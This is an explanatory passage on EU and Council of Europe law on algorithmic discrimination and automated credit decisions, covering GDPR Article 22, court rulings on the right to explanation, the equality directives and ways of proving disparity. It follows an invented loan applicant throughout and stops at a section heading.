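# EU and international law on algorithmic discrimination and automated decisions

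## The laws that apply to an automated decision

Algorithmic discrimination happens when a computer system that scores, ranks or selects people leaves members of a protected group worse off than others. Banks use such systems to decide on loans, employers to sift job applications, and public bodies to check benefit claims. Europe's rules on the subject are spread across data protection law, equality law, consumer credit law, the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) and human rights treaties, rather than set out in a single statute, and they bind different people. Some have applied for two decades, one set took effect in November 2026, and another starts at the end of 2027.

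An invented case shows how these laws fit together. In December 2026 Yasmina Benali, a 61-year-old Muslim woman of Moroccan descent, applies on a bank's website for a loan of €8,000 to buy a used car. The bank runs her details through scoring software bought from a specialist company. She scores 412 points, below the bank's cut-off of 450, and a few seconds later a refusal appears on her screen without any employee having looked at the application.

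### Who owes her what

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs what organisations may do with personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable living person, and gives that person rights against those organisations. Article 22 restricts automated decisions, which are decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's preamble gives the example of an online credit application being refused automatically.

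Most GDPR duties fall on the controller, the person or body that decides why and how to process personal data. In this case, the controller is the bank. The software company built the model but never receives Benali's file, so it is not a controller for her application. A credit bureau that calculated the score from its own records would be a controller.

The GDPR also prohibits processing special-category data unless an exception applies. This category covers information on ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, trade union membership, health, sex life or sexual orientation, along with genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone. The bank therefore needs an exception to record ethnic origin or religion, but it can record sex and age under the ordinary rules because they are not on the list.

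The AI Act regulates AI systems roughly as EU law regulates machinery or toys, by banning a few uses and setting requirements for others. The strictest requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, which include many systems used in hiring, education and public benefits, as well as systems that assess a person's creditworthiness. The provider is the body that develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, and the deployer is the body that uses it. In Benali's case, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. If the bank had developed its own scoring model, it would be both.

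Equality law and consumer credit law reach the bank more simply, as the business that refuses to lend.

### The EU and the Council of Europe

All the laws named so far come from the European Union, which has 27 member states and legislates mainly through regulations and directives. The Library of Congress' *European Union* (2023) explains that a regulation generally binds everyone directly in every member state, whereas a directive binds the states to a result and lets them choose how to achieve it. The GDPR and the AI Act are regulations, so Benali can rely on their articles directly. The equality and consumer credit rules are directives, so her claim under them rests on the national statute that implements them. She would bring her claim in a national court. If the meaning of the EU rule is unclear, that court can refer the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg,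 whose answer binds it.

The Council of Europe is a separate and larger organisation, with 46 member states, including all those of the EU. It works through treaties. The main one is the European Convention on Human Rights, which the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg enforces. Article 14 of the Convention forbids discrimination, but only in the enjoyment of the Convention's other rights, such as respect for private life; a broader ban in Protocol No. 12 binds only the states that have ratified it. Benali could not sue the bank in Strasbourg. She could complain only against her own state, for failing to protect her, and only after trying the national courts. The Council of Europe's newer convention on AI likewise puts its obligations on the parties that join it. (The similarly named Council of the EU is something else again, the EU body in which national ministers vote on legislation.)

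### Proxies and past decisions

The bank's software has a field for postcode but none for ethnic origin. A postcode can serve as a proxy, which is a neutral-looking feature that correlates with a protected characteristic. Protected characteristics are the grounds on which EU law forbids discrimination, such as sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability, age or sexual orientation.

Suppose 1,000 people apply, 200 of them of Moroccan descent. Of those 200, 120 live in one district of the city, and so do 80 of the other 800. The model deducts 40 points for that district's postcode, which affects 60 per cent of the applicants of Moroccan descent and 10 per cent of everyone else. Benali lives in the district, and without the deduction she would have scored 452 and got her loan. Deleting the postcode may change little, because a model can often infer much the same information from a combination of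 employer, shopping habits and first language.

The deduction may have come from the bank's own past decisions. If the company trained the model to predict which applications loan officers used to approve, and those officers were harder on people with Moroccan names, the model will reproduce that bias through whatever features correlate with such names. Training the model to predict repayment removes the officers' decisions from what it predicts, but they still affect who is in the training data, since a bank learns whether people repay only if it has lent to them. If the officers seldom accepted people from a group, the model's estimates for that group are based on few and possibly unrepresentative records.

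The buyer of a system can add bias, for example by using the software on a population unlike the one in the training data. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, states that harmful bias can result from what deployers do.

Benali will find it hard to notice any of this. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) points out that people who discriminate tend to reveal it through an expressed prejudice or a visibly unfair policy, while an algorithm gives its victims no comparable sign. She sees one refusal and knows nothing about the other 999 applications. The article also argues that algorithms pose a problem for equality law because the groups they sort people into may not resemble any historically protected group. If the model marked down everyone who filled in the form after midnight, and those applicants did not overlap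 with a protected group, equality law would not protect them.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

EU equality law covers two main forms of discrimination, and the defences available to a lender depend on which one is at issue.

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. It requires no hostile motive, and the law rarely permits a justification. Statistical accuracy is not a general excuse. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice struck down an exception that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on actuarial data. A credit score that deducted points for being a woman would be direct discrimination.

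Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification. To justify the rule, its user must pursue a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Avoiding bad loans is a legitimate aim, but it is much more debatable whether the bank needs the postcode for this when it could look at Benali's income and debts.

Using a proxy can be direct or indirect discrimination. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had placed its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district, out of customers' reach, but at under two metres elsewhere. The Court of Justice held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had adopted the practice for reasons connected with the residents' ethnic origin. If not, it could still be indirect discrimination. The complainant ran a shop in the district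 and was not Roma, but the Court accepted that she could rely on the directive. With a trained model, it may be that nobody chose the postcode for an ethnic reason, which makes indirect discrimination the more natural claim and lets the bank argue justification.

Neither definition in the directives specifies how large a disadvantage has to be, or with whom a court should compare the claimant. Judges settle these points case by case, considering the harm, the group and the country's history, an approach Wachter and colleagues call "contextual equality". They regard this flexibility as intended and worth keeping, but find that it has produced contradictory tests and uneven protection across Europe.

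### Which grounds the directives cover, and where

Four directives carry most of EU equality law. None covers every ground in every area of life.

| Directive | Ground | Work | Goods and services, including housing | Social security | Education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000/43 | Racial or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2000/78 | Religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation | Yes | No | No | No |
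| 2004/113 | Sex | No | Yes | No | No |
| 2006/54 | Sex | Yes | No | Occupational schemes only | No |

"Work" here includes vocational training. An older measure, Directive 79/7, covers sex in state social security.

A loan is a service, so Benali can complain under these directives of discrimination based on her ethnic origin or sex, but not her age or religion. If the bank's recruitment software had rejected her for a job, she could have relied on all four characteristics. The European Parliament's research service says this difference leaves significant protection gaps in areas including social protection, healthcare and education (EPRS, 2025). The directives also do not cover a landlord's screening program that marks down older tenants or a benefits system that flags disabled claimants.

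The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, tried to close these gaps in 2008 with a directive on discrimination outside employment based on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. It has been blocked ever since because the treaty requires every government to agree, according to SIEPS (2025), a Swedish policy institute. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Council Directive on implementing the principle of equal treatment* (2025), a progress report from that November, records that three delegations still opposed it. The objections concerned cost, legal certainty and national control over education and social protection. The OECD had told the negotiators that discrimination was more common in the areas EU law did not yet cover. The Commission announced in early 2025 that it would drop the proposal, then kept it; a spokesperson told Iraola Iribarren and Soler (2025) that it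 would fill "a major gap". Cyprus, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2026, still hoped for a deal, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council wants to focus on fight against poverty*. Even if governments have since agreed, the directive would not help Benali yet, because member states would first need time to write it into national law.

The directives set a minimum, however, and national law can go further. In 2018 Finland's equality tribunal ruled on a case very like hers. The lender Svea Ekonomi had refused a man credit for an online purchase because of a statistical score that used his age, sex, first language and place of residence. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The tribunal ordered the company to stop or pay a €100,000 fine.

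### The new rules on consumer credit

Directive 2023/2225 on consumer credit has just narrowed the gap for ordinary consumer loans across the EU. It requires states to ensure that the conditions for getting credit do not discriminate on any ground in Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including age, religion, disability and sexual orientation. It also bars discrimination by nationality or place of residence against anyone legally resident in the EU. "Place of residence" probably does not cover a postcode within one city, since the phrase appears beside nationality and seems aimed at people who borrow across borders.

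The protection is looser than in the older directives. Lenders may still offer different conditions of access where "objective criteria" justify them, and the article does not separate direct from indirect discrimination. Some allowance of this kind was necessary because Article 21 also lists property as a ground, and banks have to consider what people own when they lend. But it leaves a bank room to defend an age limit, whereas the bank could not defend a similar limit based on ethnic origin under Directive 2000/43. The newer directive does not cover mortgages or most loans above €100,000.

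Benali may have a stronger argument under the rules on what data can be used in the score. A lender must assess creditworthiness using information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, and may not use special-category data or data from social networks. A postcode is not special-category data, but it is not obviously a financial circumstance either, so she could argue that the lender should not use it. The directive also gives her a right to an explanation and to human review.

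Member states had to pass national laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023). Qué!'s *Ley de crédito al consumo* (2026) reported on 21 November that Spain had not passed its reform in time. If Benali were in Spain, she would be in a weaker position, because the Court of Justice has held since *Marshall* (1986) that a directive cannot by itself impose obligations on a private party such as a bank. She could ask a Spanish court to interpret existing law in line with the directive, as far as that law's wording allows, or claim compensation from the state for its delay, a remedy the Court created in *Francovich* (1991).

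The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems such as credit scoring have also been delayed until 2 December 2027, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

### The laws side by side

| Law | Whom it binds | What it gives Benali | In application in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The bank, as controller | Rights over her data and against automated decisions | Yes |
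| Directives 2000/43 and 2004/113 | The bank, as supplier of a service, through national law | A discrimination claim based on ethnic origin or sex | Yes |
| Directives 2000/78 and 2006/54 | Employers, through national law | Nothing for a loan; a claim if she had sought a job | Yes |
| Consumer Credit Directive 2023/2225 | The bank, as lender, through national law | Protection on more grounds, an explanation and human review | Since 20 November, where national law is in place |
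| AI Act | The software company as provider, the bank as deployer | Mainly duties that both must meet before and during use | In part; high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 |
| European Convention on Human Rights | States | A complaint against her state, after the national courts | Yes |

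## Contesting an automated decision and obtaining an explanation

Benali can start by writing to the bank, which costs nothing. Under the GDPR she can ask which of her data the bank used and how the software turned them into 412 points, and she can ask for an employee to review the refusal. The bank normally has one month to answer, with up to two more for complex requests. If the answer is poor, she can complain to the national data protection authority, go to court, or do both. Her strongest rights apply only if Article 22 covers the refusal.

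### Whether Article 22 applies

Benali's refusal easily counts as an automated decision, since nobody read her application and it cost her the loan.

Organisations can most easily try to escape the word "solely" in the definition by placing an employee at the end of the process. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, that employee's involvement must be more than token: they must have the authority and competence to change the result, and must consider all the relevant data. In April 2023 the Amsterdam court of appeal applied similar reasoning to the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found the staff's contribution little more than symbolic.

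A harder problem arises when one company calculates a score and another uses it. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA* after the German credit bureau. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. The bureau told OQ her score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that lenders make the decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse sided with SCHUFA, and OQ challenged its decision in court.

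The Court of Justice held that the score was itself an automated decision. The GDPR does not define "decision", but under its preamble a decision "may include a measure". The Court therefore read the word broadly enough to include calculating how likely someone is to repay. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA did this automatically. The national court had found that a lender "draws strongly" on the score and refuses almost every applicant whose score is too low, so the score significantly affects the applicant even though another company issues the refusal.

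The Court also considered what would happen if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not owe OQ information about its logic, because it would not have made a decision, and the lender could not supply that information because it generally does not have it. Dividing the work between two companies could therefore have left applicants unable to get the information from either.

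The court did not specify how strongly a lender must rely on a score for Article 22 to apply. A score that a loan officer weighs against payslips and a conversation with the applicant may well fall outside it. Benali does not have this difficulty, because her bank runs the software itself.

In *SCHUFA*, the Court also read Article 22's "right not to be subject" to automated decisions as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person invokes it. This settled a long-running dispute over whether the wording gives only a right to object, which would have no effect until someone used it. A bank without a valid exception therefore breaks the law with every automatic refusal, including those that nobody complains about.

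### The exceptions and their safeguards

Article 22(2) allows an automated decision only when it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person has given explicit consent.

Benali's bank would probably rely on the contract exception, and the parties would argue about the word "necessary". The authorities' guidelines interpret it narrowly, so automation is not necessary if the organisation could achieve the same goal by effective and less intrusive means. The bank would reply that it receives thousands of applications and that online customers expect an immediate answer. The Court of Justice has not yet decided between these positions.

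A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards. According to *SCHUFA*, these include sound statistical methods and measures to prevent discriminatory effects, and the law cannot override the GDPR's other principles. The German court that referred the case doubted that Germany's statute on credit scoring qualified, because it regulated how companies use a score and not how a bureau calculates one. Consent to an automated decision must be explicit and freely given, and a clause in a bank's standard terms would not be enough.

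If the bank relies on contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires it to let Benali, at a minimum, obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. The Court expects the same minimum from national laws that authorise automated decisions. Under Article 22(4), the decision also may not use special-category data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. These rules entitle Benali to a proper review of the decision, though not to the loan. To make use of that review, she needs to know why her application failed.

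### The dispute over a right to explanation

Recital 71, a numbered paragraph in the GDPR's preamble, lists a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the suitable safeguards, but the word "explanation" does not appear in Article 22. Recitals help courts interpret the articles but create no obligations themselves. Articles 13 to 15, which are binding, require the controller to give "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, as well as its significance and envisaged consequences. The controller must provide this information without being asked under Articles 13 and 14, and on request under Article 15.

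*European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (Goodman and Flaxman, 2016) concluded that the GDPR would in effect create a right to explanation. The GDPR requires companies to provide meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions, and Goodman and Flaxman reasoned that a company can do so only if a human can understand the trained model. On that view, the law would discourage the use of the most opaque kinds of machine learning.

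Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) replied with *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They distinguished an explanation of how a system works in general from an explanation of why it reached a particular result. Only Recital 71 mentions the second kind. The drafting history suggested that this was deliberate, because the European Parliament had wanted to include an explanation in the article on automated decisions and the final text left it out. Articles 13 and 14 apply when an organisation obtains the data, usually before it has made any decision, so the information it provides can only be general. Article 15 uses the same words, including "envisaged consequences", which refers to future effects. They concluded that the GDPR gave people only a limited right to be informed.

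In *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, Selbst and Powles (2017) derived the right from Articles 13 to 15 without relying on the recital. They argued that information is "meaningful" if the person receiving it, who is usually not a programmer, can understand it and use it to exercise their other rights. For example, someone cannot contest a refusal without knowing what produced it. Selbst and Powles also doubted that explanations of a model can be sharply separated from explanations of a particular decision. If a model always gives the same output for the same data, anyone who understands the model and knows the applicant's data can work out the reason for the result. A person can also make an Article 15 request after the decision.

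The textual argument against a right to explanation was reasonable, particularly on the drafting history. It was weakest on Article 15 of the GDPR, which uses the same wording as Articles 13 and 14. Identical wording should usually be read the same way, but doing so here makes little sense when a person requests information after a refusal.

### What the Court settled in 2025

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by the bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was good. An Austrian court ruled that the bureau had failed to give her meaningful information about the logic involved in the check. The court enforcing that ruling then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what information the bureau had to disclose.

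*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on its judgment, states that the customer is entitled to an explanation. The controller must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Sending her the algorithm is not enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible.

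The suggestion about different data resembles a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what change in a person's data would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed this method in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2018). Given a person's data *x* and a model *f*, a program searches for the *x′* closest to *x* for which *f(x′)* is the desired result. The company does not have to reveal the model, but it must choose how to measure distance, for instance whether one late payment is a bigger change than two house moves, and that choice affects which explanation the applicant receives.

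A hypothetical credit-scoring model illustrates what the ruling requires. A lender starts every applicant at 600 points, deducts 40 for each late payment and 30 for each recent move, and accepts anyone with at least 550. One applicant, Marek, has one late payment and two recent moves.

| Marek's record | Calculation | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One late payment, two moves (the actual record) | 600 − 40 − 60 | 500 | Refused |
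| One late payment, one move | 600 − 40 − 30 | 530 | Refused |
| One late payment, no moves | 600 − 40 | 560 | Accepted |
| No late payment, two moves | 600 − 60 | 540 | Refused |
| No late payment, one move | 600 − 30 | 570 | Accepted |

If the lender writes that Marek "did not meet our criteria on payment history and residential stability", it has not explained how it used his data. Sending only the formula would also be insufficient, but the model is so simple that the lender would need to add little more than Marek's own figures. Attributing the refusal to the late payment would be misleading, because he would have been refused even without it.

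"You would have been accepted if you had not moved twice" is true and useful, but it probably does not satisfy the Court on its own because it omits the late payment and the size of each deduction. A sufficient answer would state that the lender counted one late payment and two moves, give their dates, and explain that the late payment lowered his score by 40 points and the moves by 60. It would add that he would have passed without the moves, but that removing only the late payment would not have been enough. Marek can then check the record. If the lender has mistaken a holiday address for a move, correcting it raises his score only to 530, so he knows he must find a second error or argue that moves should count less. The same answer may help someone prove discrimination.

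Banks that buy their software often object that the formula belongs to the supplier. According to the Court, a controller who believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. National law may not automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake. Benali's bank therefore cannot refuse him an explanation simply by citing its contract with the software company.

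The judgment largely supports Selbst and Powles, since it finds the right to an explanation in Article 15 and applies it to a decision already made. Critics of a broader right were correct that the law does not oblige a company to publish its model. The duty to explain the logic is certain only for automated decisions, so a bank whose employee genuinely makes the decision may have to explain much less under the GDPR.

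### Enforcement and an unresolved case

The privacy blog datenschutz notizen reports that two authorities applied these rulings to companies in September 2025. In the Austrian case, the energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft confirmed an online application and rejected it about a minute later because of a score from the credit bureau KSV1870. Austria's authority found that both companies had made automated decisions and had told the applicant too little. It accepted that the supplier's decision was necessary for a contract. But KSV1870 had no contract with the applicant, no legal authorisation and no explicit consent, so the authority banned it from scoring that person for automated decisions unless the person consents.

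Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 on 30 September for answering rejected credit card applicants with boilerplate. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for violating these rights. The Austrian order protects only one complainant, so other applicants may have to bring their own complaints, even though the same reasoning would apply to them.

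The Court of Justice is being asked to interpret "necessary" in *Universal Versand* (C-568/25). The facts come from *Verzoek om een prejudiciële beslissing* (2025), the request for a ruling from the Austrian supreme court (Oberster Gerichtshof). An Austrian consumer association is suing a mail-order company that receives 50,000 to 60,000 orders a month, about 90 per cent of them on invoice or by instalments. The company automatically refuses those payment methods to new customers whom its credit bureau does not know or rates "red". Customers rated "green" pass, and an employee checks those rated "yellow". Customers who are refused can still pay by credit card or PayPal. The company's own rating uses factors including address, age and product type, and treats a paid email account as a sign of lower risk.

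The lower courts found no significant effect, because customers still had reasonable ways to pay, and said human checks would be impossible at that volume. The Oberster Gerichtshof tends to agree with them about the effects but asks whether *SCHUFA* requires a different answer. It also asks whether automation is necessary if people could do the work with reasonable effort, and who must prove that the data used are suitable for predicting default. If volume and customers' impatience are enough to make automation necessary, almost any online lender can use the contract exception. No ruling appears to have followed by early December 2026.

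### How much human review helps

The right to human intervention rests on the assumption that a person will notice the software's mistakes. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested a version of that assumption. In the study, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending choices with advice from an AI system. Some received advice from a system that discriminated, and others from one programmed to be fair.

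The professionals followed the discriminatory advice as often as the fair advice, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their choices showed less gender bias when they used the fair system, though their own prejudices still had an effect. In follow-up interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The study also found that staff needed guidance on when to overrule the system.

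These participants saw the advice before they chose, whereas an employee who reviews Benali's refusal will also have her letter and perhaps an explanation that draws attention to the postcode. That may prompt more scrutiny, which the experiment does not rule out. But *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 such policies and also concluded that people are generally unable to do what they require.

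Review is likely to work best on errors visible in a single file, such as a debt that belongs to someone else. An employee looking at one application cannot see that the postcode deduction affects applicants of Moroccan descent far more often than others. Benali should therefore ask the reviewer to reconsider the score without the postcode, not just check it again.

### Explanations when a human decides

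Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills the gap the GDPR leaves for decisions that a person makes with the help of software. It covers decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit-scoring systems, if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it would matter to Benali mainly if a loan officer had approved the refusal.

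It is doubtful that anyone can use the Article 86 right to an explanation yet. Article 86 is outside the chapter that the EU postponed, and the Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are in the postponed chapter. A claimant could argue that Annex III already identifies these systems. It is safer to assume that the right cannot operate before 2 December 2027, and that systems already on the market by then may be exempt until their design changes significantly.

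In *Yettel Bulgaria* (C-806/24), a Bulgarian court made an early reference to the Court of Justice on Article 86 of the AI Act. A telecoms company had sued a customer over unpaid bills, and he argued that its automatic calculation of fees entitled him to an explanation. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) reports that the reference, made in November 2024, contains 17 questions. Phone billing is not among the uses listed in Annex III, so the case seems poorly suited to defining the right to an explanation. NOVA Consumer Lab's *Review of the case law of the European Court of Justice* (2026) reports a ruling on default penalties in telecoms contracts, but it is unclear whether that ruling came in this case.

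Two directives offer more immediate help where states have implemented them. The Consumer Credit Directive entitles applicants to a clear explanation of any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing, including its logic and risks. Applicants can also state their view and have a person review the assessment and the decision. The Platform Work Directive 2024/2831, which states had to implement by 2 December 2026, entitles people who work through apps to an explanation and human review of decisions that an automated system makes or supports. It also requires a human to decide whether to suspend or close an account.

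### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to replace the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions with a statement of when organisations may make them. The exceptions would stay, but a company could treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. According to Recital 38 of the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), which marks changes to the original proposal, the Commission wanted greater legal certainty. It would also have required companies to choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods.

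The amendment has some merit. *SCHUFA* already permits automated decisions under the exceptions, and a bank cannot plan well if it must guess whether a court will find its process "necessary". The objection is that the amendment would resolve this uncertainty almost entirely in the bank's favour. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, warns in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the amendment could make automated decisions easier to justify in contractual settings. Comparing one automated method with another would also never require the bank to consider having an employee make the decision. Article 22(3) would still provide for human review afterwards, but this is a weak substitute given the Joint Research Centre's results.

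EDRi confirms that the Council's draft of 20 February 2026 deleted the amendment. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that national governments agreed their negotiating position on the whole package on 21 October. Talks can start only when Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027 (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The amendment could return in those talks, but the existing Article 22 governs Benali's refusal.

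The same package could make it harder to ask for an explanation. The Commission wanted to let controllers refuse access requests from people who abuse the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A bank might use that wording against someone preparing a discrimination claim. The February draft replaced it with a test of demonstrable abusive intention. The Court of Justice has already moved some way in that direction. Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of 'abusive' request for access* reports that in March 2026 the court allowed a company to refuse a request made solely to seek compensation for an alleged GDPR breach. Benali has a much better reason for her request, because she wants to know why she did not get a loan.

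## Proving that an automated system discriminates

Benali now knows that she lost 40 points and was refused the loan because of her postcode. But a claim of indirect discrimination depends on information about the other applicants, which she still doesn't have.

Wachter and colleagues reviewed judgments of the Court of Justice and national courts to work out what a claimant has to establish. She must show that a harm has occurred or probably will, that it significantly affects a protected group, and that this group fares disproportionately worse than others in a similar situation. If she does, she has established prima facie discrimination. The court may then presume discrimination, and the defendant must disprove or justify it.

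### Whom to compare

A court needs to know everyone to whom the rule applies. In *Voß* (2007), the Court of Justice wanted figures for the whole of Germany, not just Berlin, because the disputed rule on part-time work applied nationally. Benali's bank uses one model for all its online applicants, so they are the natural pool for comparison in her claim. The pool is harder to define when a company such as Amazon filters candidates for a job. It might be everyone who could have seen the advertisement, everyone who applied, or only applicants who met the minimum requirements, and the gap between groups may depend on which pool the court uses.

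The claimant must also define the disadvantaged group. In *Parris* (2016), a retired lecturer could not get a survivor's pension for his male partner because they had not formed a civil partnership before he turned 60, although Irish law did not allow one until later. The Court held that a rule that does not discriminate on the basis of age or sexual orientation alone cannot discriminate on the basis of the two combined. Benali therefore has to show a disadvantage linked to her ethnic origin or to her sex, and it is not enough to show that the model disadvantages women of Moroccan descent in particular.

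*Jyske Finans* (2017) also concerned a car loan. A Danish lender had demanded extra identification from a Danish citizen because he was born in Bosnia. The Court held that a country of birth does not establish ethnic origin, and it asked for "a specific concrete comparison" between groups. Figures on everyone born outside the EU would therefore do little to help Benali. A Swedish labour court was more generous, accepting that a language requirement could disadvantage anyone who was not Swedish, although it found the requirement justified.

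### How large the disadvantage must be

The Court of Justice usually asks whether a rule affects "considerably more" or "far more" people from the protected group, without giving a number. In *Moreno* (2012), the Court found it enough that women made up 80 per cent of the people affected. Advocate General Léger, advising the Court in *Nolte* (1995), thought 60 per cent would probably be too low.

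Those figures do not imply a threshold between them. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court said that a smaller gap could count as evidence of discrimination if it was persistent and fairly constant over a long period. The case concerned a British rule requiring workers to have two years in a job before they could claim unfair dismissal. About 77 per cent of men and 69 per cent of women met it, and the Court did not consider that difference large enough on its face.

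According to the same judgment, the best way to compare the figures is to set the proportions of men who can and cannot meet the requirement against the same proportions for women. Wachter and colleagues call this the Court's "gold standard" and show that judges often ignore it and look only at the people who lost out. This can hide a disparity, because a firm's rejected candidates might be a balanced mix of sexes and ethnic groups while everyone it hired was a white man.

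### Getting the evidence

Claimants do not always need statistics. In *Schnorbus* (2000), the Court found without figures that preferring job applicants who had done compulsory military service disadvantaged women, since only men had to do it. A local judge may likewise know who lives in Benali's district, but common knowledge would not help if the model had used her shopping habits instead.

The figures a claimant needs to prove that a bank's system discriminates are in the bank's records, if they exist at all. In *Kelly* (2011), the EU Court of Justice held that EU equality law gave a man rejected for a course at University College Dublin no right to see the other applicants' files. In *Meister* (2012), it similarly held that an engineer had no right to know whether the company that rejected her had hired someone else. But it added that a refusal to disclose any information can count towards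 a presumption of discrimination.

An older case may help Benali more. In *Danfoss* (1989), employees could not work out how their employer had set their pay. The Court held that once women showed they earned less on average, the employer had to prove its system did not discriminate. A bank with an opaque model is in much the same position, although someone still has to find the average gap. Data protection law need not prevent them from finding it. In *Norra Stockholm Bygg* (2023), the Court held that a judge may order disclosure of documents containing other people's data after weighing everyone's interests.

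Public bodies can be just as reluctant to disclose how their systems work. Campaigners in France used a freedom of information request to investigate how the family benefits agency, CNAF, scores claimants for risk. *Legal Protection Against Algorithmic Discrimination in Europe* (Xenidis, 2025) reports that the campaigners received only the code of earlier models and redacted lists of variables.

### How the bank can answer

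If the burden shifts, the bank can deny that the gap has anything to do with ethnic origin. In *Bilka* (1986), a department store had excluded many part-time workers from its pension scheme. It pointed out that women received 81.3 per cent of its pensions but made up only 72 per cent of its staff. Benali's bank might say that the applicants it refused had lower incomes or larger debts.

Alternatively, it can accept that the postcode rule has this effect and justify the rule. It would have to show that the postcode improves its predictions even when it knows an applicant's income and debts. If the improvement is tiny, the rule is hardly necessary. If it is substantial, the court must decide whether better predictions are worth the harm to people of Moroccan descent. Wachter and colleagues doubt that business reasons alone can justify the rule.

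### Why a metric cannot decide the case

Computer scientists have devised many fairness metrics, some of which use a threshold from the United States. Under the American "four-fifths" rule of thumb, a group's selection rate is suspect if it is less than 80 per cent of the most successful group's rate, but European courts have no equivalent rule.

*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* argues that developers should not write a threshold for discrimination into software, because doing so takes the decision away from judges, regulators and legislators, who alone have the democratic legitimacy to make it. Under the paper's approach, contextual equality, these institutions choose which people to examine, which groups to compare and how large a gap to accept. Because a model's discrimination may be visible only across thousands of decisions, the paper also recommends that automated systems produce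 standard statistics that both sides can use in court.

This is persuasive as an account of what judges do, but it leaves developers to decide whether a gap is acceptable before they release a model. A court may not tell them whether they were right until years later.

### Three ways to measure disparity

Wachter and colleagues compare three measures. D is the protected group's share of the people refused, and A is its share of the people accepted.

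| Measure | Condition |
|---|---|
| Demographic disparity | D > A |
| Negative dominance | D > 50% > A |
| Conditional demographic disparity (CDD) | D > A among people who share a chosen attribute |

Negative dominance is the paper's name for a test that courts have often applied without stating it. The test worked reasonably well in the early sex discrimination cases because women are about half the population, and for a group of that size it gives the same result as demographic disparity.

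The negative dominance test fails minorities because it requires a protected group to make up more than half of those refused. If a firm with 100 white and 10 black employees denies a bonus to all 10 black employees and 10 of the white ones, black employees make up exactly half of those refused, so there is no negative dominance. There is clear demographic disparity, however, because black employees make up 50 per cent of those refused and none of those who received the bonus. If the firm still refused every black employee, it could eliminate this disparity only by refusing every white employee too. A company can also avoid negative dominance by dividing women into ethnic subgroups until none is a majority of those refused.

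D and A can also mislead when a group is very small, because the gap between them can be small even if everyone in the group is rejected. In the paper's example, an employer rejects men with beards. On its assumptions, Sikhs would be only about 2 per cent of the men rejected and none of those accepted, a gap of about two percentage points. But the employer would have accepted nearly two-thirds of other men and no Sikhs. The comparison in *Seymour-Smith* shows this difference more clearly, so a court should see each group's acceptance rate alongside D and A.

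### The Berkeley admissions figures

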